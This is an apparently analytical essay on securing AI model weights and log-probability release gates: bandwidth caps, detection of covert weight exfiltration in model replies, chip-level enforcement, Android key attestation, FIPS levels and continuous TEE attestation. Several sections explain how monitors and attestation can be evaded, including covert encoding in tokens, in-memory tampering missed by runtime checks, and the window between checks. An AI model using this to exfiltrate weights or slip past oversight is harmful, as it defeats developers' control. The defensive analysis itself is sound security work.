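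Even a tight bandwidth limit does little to protect small secrets. At the Level 4 rate, an attacker would need six days to extract the 820 megabytes of logit vectors that reveal a hidden size of 4,096, and a fraction of a second to extract a 32-byte model key. Bandwidth limits therefore cannot replace a release counter or careful control of keys.

A thief might also hide data in ordinary replies by influencing the model's choice of words. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a way to detect this by checking whether replies are consistent with the model's normal operation. Across four models, the method quickly detected the cruder attacks, but within the 250 responses allowed it missed some that carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, while a 256-bit key would take roughly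 8,500, or little more than two long replies.

### A limit in software and a limit in the cable

A network administrator can set a limit of 10 megabits a second in the software of a router whose hardware can send 10 gigabits. Users would normally notice no difference between this and a link that physically cannot go faster. But anyone who takes control of the router can remove the software limit with a command or two, and could then send out a terabyte in 13 minutes. To get past a physical limit, they would have to send someone into the building with new equipment.

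The physical limit on bandwidth works only if it covers every route out of the data centre. Ten separate links of 10 megabits a second would together carry a terabyte in 22 hours, and one forgotten maintenance connection could be faster than all of them. The limit also applies to legitimate transfers, so when a company needs to copy a new model to another site, staff have to carry it there or install a faster link.

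Software can raise an alarm, or block one suspicious transfer and let the rest continue, whereas a slow cable carries stolen weights and ordinary replies alike. A cautious developer would use the cable to cap the transfer rate and software to monitor the traffic within that cap. Anthropic says its limits have already helped it to understand how data leaves its systems and to detect intrusions. It describes them as restrictions on network traffic, does not say that hardware sets the rate, and considers fully isolated networks a possible later step. It says it aims for a rate so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected.

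### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times based its report on security assessments and cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the ratings. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Free Press Journal (2026).

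Anonymous accounts of unpublished assessments are weak evidence by themselves, but Anthropic has conceded the main point. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. Companies seldom gain from such admissions, although the statement about other developers makes this one less embarrassing. The admission is also consistent with the May 2025 controls, which left both kinds of attacker out of scope.

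An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, Proto Thema reports. In 2025, Babel's *FT* described OpenAI keeping much of its technology on isolated systems and blocking any internet connection it had not specifically approved. These measures are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell from such descriptions how much protection would remain if an administrator were dishonest.

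If RAND's estimate is right, a company slightly below Level 3 could reach it within a year. Reaching Level 5 would change how the company works. Rosen listed isolated systems, tighter supply chains and less employee access, and warned that these could slow model development. The six-week delay gives some idea of how much, though Anthropic has not said that the delay raised its security level.

### Enforcement built into AI chips

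Some researchers want to build enforcement into the AI chip itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system whose main parts are a "Guarantee Processor", which checks the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the chip and processor from tampering. The system is mainly meant to let a developer prove to a regulator or another country how it is using its chips, without revealing how it builds its models. It could in principle also help control what leaves a chip.

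For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour placing the Guarantee Processor in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, perhaps in place of the network controller. It can then check the traffic without relying on the chip's internal workings. Changing the rules would require approval from a set number of parties chosen in advance, so the machine's owner could not install more permissive rules alone.

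The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, which is enough to prove what a machine did in the past but may not deter a thief who needs only one copy of the weights. A tamper-responsive enclosure would permanently disable the chip before an attacker could extract its keys. TEE.fail showed that current servers lack this protection. However, a false alarm would also disable the chip, which would be an expensive loss.

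Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build the system:

- Circuits inside the chip or on its board would be the most secure, but would need the manufacturer's help and years of preparation.
- Parts added to existing chips would arrive sooner, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.
- New firmware could be faster still. It would usually need the manufacturer's signature, and an attacker with the chip in hand might get around the signature check by disturbing its voltage at the right moment.
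- Software on the processors that manage the chips is the easiest to deploy, and depends on the security of existing TEEs.

They estimate that adding the circuits to leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, chips with the built-in version would displace the others between about 2030 and 2034.

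Petrie and Aarne also list large-scale deployment by 2027 among their design goals. Only the three quicker routes could come close to that date, and they protect less well against someone who holds the hardware. The prototype they mention measures a chip's power use from outside, which is far from being a tamper-responsive enclosure that controls the chip's data. A developer choosing protections for a partner's servers today can plan to use limited cables, guards and imperfect TEEs, but not these chips.

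## How certification schemes grade a security claim

RAND's levels rate a whole organisation against a class of attacker, which is too coarse for a release gate. A gate can check permissions inside protected hardware but keep its count in a file that an administrator can restore to an earlier version. An assurance level describes how strong the grounds are for believing that a protection holds against a stated attacker, so a gate's level may differ between properties. Android phones have separated such properties for cryptographic keys since 2016.

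### Three labels for a key on a phone

A bank may want its customers to approve payments with a signing key that cannot leave their phones. At first the bank had no reliable way to check where the key was, because Android believed whatever the key-storage software reported about itself. Android's *Key and ID attestation* describes the remedy, which arrived with Android 7.0. The phone issues a signed certificate that gives the key one of three labels:

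| Label | Where the key is | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The ordinary Android system | The phone runs an approved, unmodified system |
| TrustedEnvironment | A TEE | The TEE resists remote attacks well and direct hardware attacks moderately well |
| StrongBox | A separate security chip | The chip resists both kinds of attack well, including physical tampering and side channels |

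Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* describes the StrongBox chip as certified and tamper-resistant.

Anyone can write "StrongBox" in a certificate, so the bank can trust the label only if it can trust the signature. Phones too old for hardware attestation produce certificates of the same form, but sign them with a key that is public in Android's source code. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells the bank to confirm that the certificates lead back to Google's root key and that Google has revoked none of them. The bank should do this on its own server, because a compromised phone might falsely report that the checks succeeded. If they do succeed, the key is in hardware "that Google believes to be secure".

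Google's information about a phone can be out of date. The certificate describes the phone at the moment it created the key, and someone may later extract an attestation key and use it to sign false labels. Google looks for leaked keys in various places, including social media and other public sites. It usually revokes a leaked key within several days of finding it, but may take longer when revoking it would affect many devices.

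### A hardware key with a software limit

The certificate also contains two lists of rules for the key. The TEE or StrongBox enforces one list, and the Android system enforces the other. A key can have rules in both.

This matters most for limits on how many times an app may use a key. TEEs have little secure storage, according to a comment in Android's interface code, as copied by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android. No TEE is therefore likely to enforce a limit above one use, and the phone must label such a limit as software-enforced. A later version in the e Foundation's copy changes that label to "KEYSTORE", the name of the Android component that counts the uses. A key with a limit of 100 uses can therefore be held in hardware while software enforces the limit.

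The software count works much like the one in Das's release gate. Code from OmniROM, another version of Android, subtracts each use in a database transaction, so someone who could restore an earlier copy of the database could presumably restore the uses too.

Some TEEs can limit a key to a single use. A test in the e Foundation's *Merge "Add more tests for limited use key feature"* requires this of TEEs that support rollback resistance, which means that a deleted key stays deleted even if someone restores an old copy. A budget of 100 releases could in principle consist of 100 single-use keys, though these would take up more of the scarce storage. According to Wu's *Limited use key* (2021), developers can find out whether a phone's hardware can enforce any use limit, only a limit of one, or none at all.

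An operator of a release gate could copy the two lists. The operator might put the binding of permissions under hardware and the count under software, so a partner would see which of them an administrator could undo.

### Physical protection under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, devices and programs that store keys and encrypt data. Its physical requirements rise over four levels:

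- Level 1 requires ordinary production-grade parts.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show when someone has opened the device.
- Level 3 requires the device to erase its secret keys when someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 extends this detection to the whole enclosure and adds protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Accredited laboratories test each module. The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results and issue the certificates. A certificate is much better evidence than a supplier's word, but the buyer still has to confirm that the device in the server is the version the laboratory tested. The level alone can also mislead, because the physical requirements do not apply to a module made only of software. A program can therefore earn a Level 2 certificate without a physical seal.

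FIPS 140-3 covers the cryptographic module, not the system around it. A release gate could sign its permissions in a Level 3 device but keep its count of past releases in an ordinary database. The operator could truthfully advertise "FIPS 140-3 Level 3 cryptography" even though restoring an older backup of the database would reset the count and let the gate exceed its release budget.

### A fresh signature on an old measurement

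TEE attestation has the same weakness as a phone's certificate, since its measurement describes a past state of the program. Suppose a server starts a release gate at 9:00, and the hardware measures the program. At 9:05, an intruder sends a malformed request that exploits a bug and changes one variable in memory, so the gate treats log-probabilities as ordinary text. At 9:10, a relying party sends a new nonce and requests an attestation. The hardware signs the nonce together with the 9:00 measurement, and every check succeeds even though the gate's behaviour has changed.

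The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement it covers still dates from launch. Measuring the program file again would not help, because the intruder did not change the file. A program's behaviour also depends on the requests, settings and data it receives after launch, which the launch measurement cannot include.

A program can also load more code while it runs. This is common in AI services written in Python, and file measurements may miss it, as Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, point out. They wrote the framework at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, together with staff from the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. It asks operators to keep collecting evidence for as long as the program runs, in three layers:

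| Layer | What it should establish | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE is genuine and has acceptable firmware | Signed hardware report, firmware versions, proof that debugging is off | Launch and later checks |
| Image | The software is what the parties approved | Hashes and signatures of programs and settings; an integrity check as the weights are decrypted | Launch, and whenever a component changes |
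| Runtime | The software still behaves as expected | Changes to the operating system's kernel, newly started programs, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

If any active layer fails, the relying party should withdraw its trust, for example by refusing to release further keys. But the framework lets an operator use only the platform layer, or only the platform and image layers, if it discloses the choice. An operator can therefore claim to follow the framework even if no one monitors the program after launch.

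In the sixty seconds between checks, an intruder could also send out 75 gigabytes at 10 gigabits a second. Spina and colleagues recommend a time-out of twice the interval for missing reports. An intruder who blocks the reports could therefore send out 150 gigabytes, more than the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights. Attestation would reveal the theft too late, so a slow cable or a strict list of permitted connections would have to prevent it.

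### Gaps that the operator must declare

The runtime layer can detect crude break-ins, such as a serving program that suddenly opens a command shell. It would probably miss the intruder in the example above, who started no program and opened no connection. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) excludes from its scope attacks that only change valid data in memory, such as switching a user's status to administrator. Switching an output's label from privileged to ordinary is the same kind of attack. The log-probabilities could then leave over the customer's usual connection, whose contents the runtime layer does not inspect.

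Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose how they check the kernel and what their method cannot detect. For instance, the basic checks compare the kernel's main tables with known good copies, but an attacker can redirect a kernel function without changing those tables. An operator who does not look for such redirections must say so. The disclosure rule is probably the framework's most useful one for release control, because an operator who had to publish "does not detect mislabelled outputs" next to a passing verdict would find it harder to oversell that verdict.

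The annex also excludes physical attacks and assumes that nobody has compromised the chips' signing keys. TEE.fail and the attack on AMD's Milan chips have compromised those keys on some hardware. More frequent reports would not help on that hardware, because anyone with the key can forge reports just as often.

### Who vouches for the evidence

A relying party seldom checks a chip's signature alone. The framework asks operators to disclose which of three trust anchors stands behind each piece of evidence:

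- With a silicon-rooted anchor, the certificates lead straight to the chipmaker's public root key, and the relying party trusts only the chipmaker's certificates.
- With a provider-mediated anchor, the cloud company checks some of the evidence and signs a token with the result, so the relying party trusts the cloud company as well.
- With a vendor-service-mediated anchor, the chipmaker runs an online service that checks the evidence, and the relying party trusts the people who run it.

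One server can mix the three types of anchor, such as a silicon-rooted anchor for the processor and the vendor's service for the GPU. Spina and colleagues decline to rank the three because each suits some users, but the choice often matters a great deal for release control. If a developer wants protection from the cloud company's administrators, a token from that company's own service is weak evidence. The annex covers an attacker who hacks a verification service or coerces it into approving bad evidence, and notes that accepting only silicon-rooted anchors excludes this attacker.

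### A dishonest publisher

Raw evidence about a running kernel can amount to gigabytes and may reveal private information, so the framework keeps it on the machine. A program called the appraiser, running inside the TEE or next to it, compares the evidence with reference values. A publisher then sends the signed results to relying parties. A compromised publisher might hide a failed result or resend an old passing one.

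Spina and colleagues propose three defences. First, the publisher forwards evidence signed by the TEE but does not have the TEE's keys, so it cannot forge a pass. Second, a relying party that receives no result before a time-out treats this as a failure. Third, the results also go to a public log that nobody can rewrite, where a mismatch with what the publisher forwarded would expose the publisher. The log works best if the appraiser writes to it directly. If the publisher sent the results to both the log and the relying party, it could withhold the same failure from each, and only the time-out would reveal a problem.

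None of this helps if the appraiser is misconfigured or has been tampered with. Spina and colleagues concede that such an appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority", and suggest measuring its settings too.

Each message carries a number that must be higher than the last, which stops replays. The framework resets this number after a reboot and requires a complete new attestation. That is sensible for messages, but a release budget that reset on reboot would be useless. An operator who reports a "monotonic counter" should specify what it counts and what happens to it when the machine restarts.

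The framework is a public review draft from May 2026, and parts of it, including the guidance on GPUs, are not yet requirements. The annex says that nobody has done a formal threat assessment, and it leaves testing the defences on a working system for later. Its authors include an interested party. The deepest kernel check needs a specialised service, and the annex names Invary's product as an example, although the framework says it endorses no product. Readers can easily verify the description of the launch-time gap by reasoning, but nobody knows how often the runtime checks would catch a real intruder.

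### A claim no stronger than its weakest part

Sergeev and Ikher (2026), in *The Witnessed Execution Protocol (WEXP)*, propose a rule for how much a record of an AI system's action may claim. Their individual draft, which the IETF has not adopted, grades such records from 0 to 5. In simplified form,

verified level ≤ min(claimed level, level the observation point supports, level the recording software supports).

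A network proxy's record supports at most Level 2, because the proxy can detect a request but not whether the action took place. If the record is labeled Level 4, the verifier lowers it to Level 2 or below. A chain of records gets the level of its weakest record. In a release gate, the same rule would stop an operator from using strong attestation of the program to raise the grade of a count stored in an ordinary file.

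But the scale measures how closely something observed an action, not who could corrupt the observer, so a number is a poor substitute for naming the attacker. Sergeev and Ikher give the same base level to a monitor in an ordinary kernel as to one in a TEE, although an administrator can replace the first far more easily. They also acknowledge that a record does not prove it came from its stated source, and the self-reported fields in Das's draft have the same problem.

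### What each design can claim

The table below applies this to a release gate. Each cell gives the strongest claim allowed, the evidence it needs and the attacker it excludes. The TEE columns assume that the model and the gate share one TEE with no known unpatched flaw. In those columns, "administrator" means someone without physical access. The last column is conditional because nobody has published a working gate at an accelerator's exit.

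| Property | Ordinary process | TEE without a protected counter | TEE with a protected counter | Enforcement at the accelerator's exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to one release | A permission works for one output and recipient. Evidence: substitution tests and a secret signing key. Excludes: customers | The host also cannot steal the key and forge permissions. Evidence: attestation, and proof that the key stays in the TEE. Excludes: customers, administrators | Same claim, evidence and attackers as without the counter | The chip releases only the output named in the permission. Evidence: attested firmware and substitution tests on the chip. Excludes: customers, administrators, and intruders who control neither the firmware nor the key |
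| Replay | A used permission fails while the database is intact. Evidence: replay tests. Excludes: customers | A used permission fails until someone restarts the gate from an old file. Evidence: replay tests and attestation. Excludes: customers | A used permission stays used after a restart. Evidence: replay tests after restoring old files. Excludes: customers, administrators | The same, if the chip remembers used permissions without power. Evidence: replay tests after a power cut. Excludes: customers, administrators |
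| Simultaneous use | Two requests cannot both take the last unit. Evidence: race tests on one database. Excludes: customers | The limit holds within one running copy. Evidence: race tests and attestation. Excludes: customers, but not administrators who start a second copy | The limit holds across copies that share the counter. Evidence: tests with cloned gates. Excludes: customers, administrators | The limit holds on one chip. Evidence: race tests, repeated across chips if they share a budget. Excludes: customers, administrators |
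| Rollback | The count survives an ordinary restart. Evidence: restart tests. Excludes: customers | Nobody outside the TEE can edit the count, but the host can restore an old one. Evidence: tests with altered files. Excludes: administrators who edit, but not those who restore | Old files cannot refill the budget. Evidence: restore tests, and proof of where the counter is stored and that it confirms each increase. Excludes: administrators | The same, if the chip has a permanent counter. Evidence: restore and power-cut tests. Excludes: administrators |
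| Alternate exit paths | No other customer interface returns the same data. Evidence: a review of every interface. Excludes: customers | The host's software also cannot read the output from memory. Evidence: attestation of processor and GPU, and a review of all code in the TEE. Excludes: customers, administrators | Same claim, evidence and attackers; a counter closes no path | Privileged output leaves the chip only through the gate. Evidence: attested settings for memory transfers, links and debuggers, and attempts to get around them. Excludes: administrators, intruders in the host's software |
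| Proof to outsiders | The operator states that the gate is running. Evidence: the operator's word or an inspection. Excludes: nobody, if the operator lies | This machine loaded the approved gate. Evidence: a fresh report that the outsider checks. Excludes: operators who swap the program | The gate also uses a counter that the operator cannot reset. Evidence: a signed counter value tied to the gate's report. Excludes: operators who swap the program or restore files | The chip itself checks what leaves. Evidence: a signed report covering the firmware and every exit. Excludes: operators who control all the host's software |

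Adding the counter changes nothing in the rows on binding and exit paths, so an operator should not claim an improvement there. Everything in the first column excludes only customers, which is still useful because the large distillation campaigns came through customer accounts.

### Two descriptions of one gate

A company that ran Das's Python gate, with a secret key in place of the published one, could describe it honestly like this:

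> "Our software limits each partner account to 100 responses with log-probabilities. It has passed tests with replayed and simultaneous requests. It keeps the count in an ordinary database, so our administrators could reset it, and they could also read log-probabilities from memory. Outsiders cannot verify that the software is running."

The same company could write this about the same program:

> "Every release of log-probabilities requires a cryptographically authenticated, single-use permission. Our gate fails closed, enforces a strict budget and runs on servers equipped for confidential computing."

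Each part of the second statement could be true. The program uses keyed hashes and refuses a release when a check fails, and the servers may well have TEEs that nobody has switched on. But a reader would still conclude that hardware protects the budget from the company's own staff. The honest version avoids this mainly by naming the administrator. A buyer who receives the second version can get the same information by asking who could obtain the 101st response, and how.

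### When the lab runs both the model and the gate

When a partner hosts a developer's model, the developer needs proof of attestation and can withhold the decryption key if attestation fails. A lab that runs both the model and the gate already has the key and the weights, so no outsider can withhold them. If the lab's gate fails attestation, the failure has no automatic consequence.

The lab's managers may still want proof about their own administrators. The slowdown could be modest, since Zhou and colleagues cite a measurement of less than 7% overhead for most language-model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. But the proof means little if the same administrators can approve a gate that has no limit, so a separate security team has to control the list of approved gates and the key service. Without that division, the lab would do better to spend the money on access controls and monitoring.

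Customers are more likely to care about who can read their prompts, or whether they are getting the model they pay for, than to need proof that a lab limits access to its own log-probabilities. In one audit that Zhou and colleagues describe, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave outputs that did not match the published weights. A TEE could help these customers if the provider cooperated, but many services put a load balancer in front of their servers that ends the customer's encrypted connection. Spina and colleagues warn that this breaks the link between the attested machine and the connection the customer sees.

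A regulator or rival lab that wants assurance about release limits has a harder problem, because valid attestations from 100 servers are good evidence only about those 100. The lab being checked could run an ungated copy of the model on another server. The outsider would need a reliable list of every machine that holds the weights, including those with copies left over from training, and attestation reports don't provide one. Inspectors would have to compile the list on site. Attestation could then cover the listed machines between visits.
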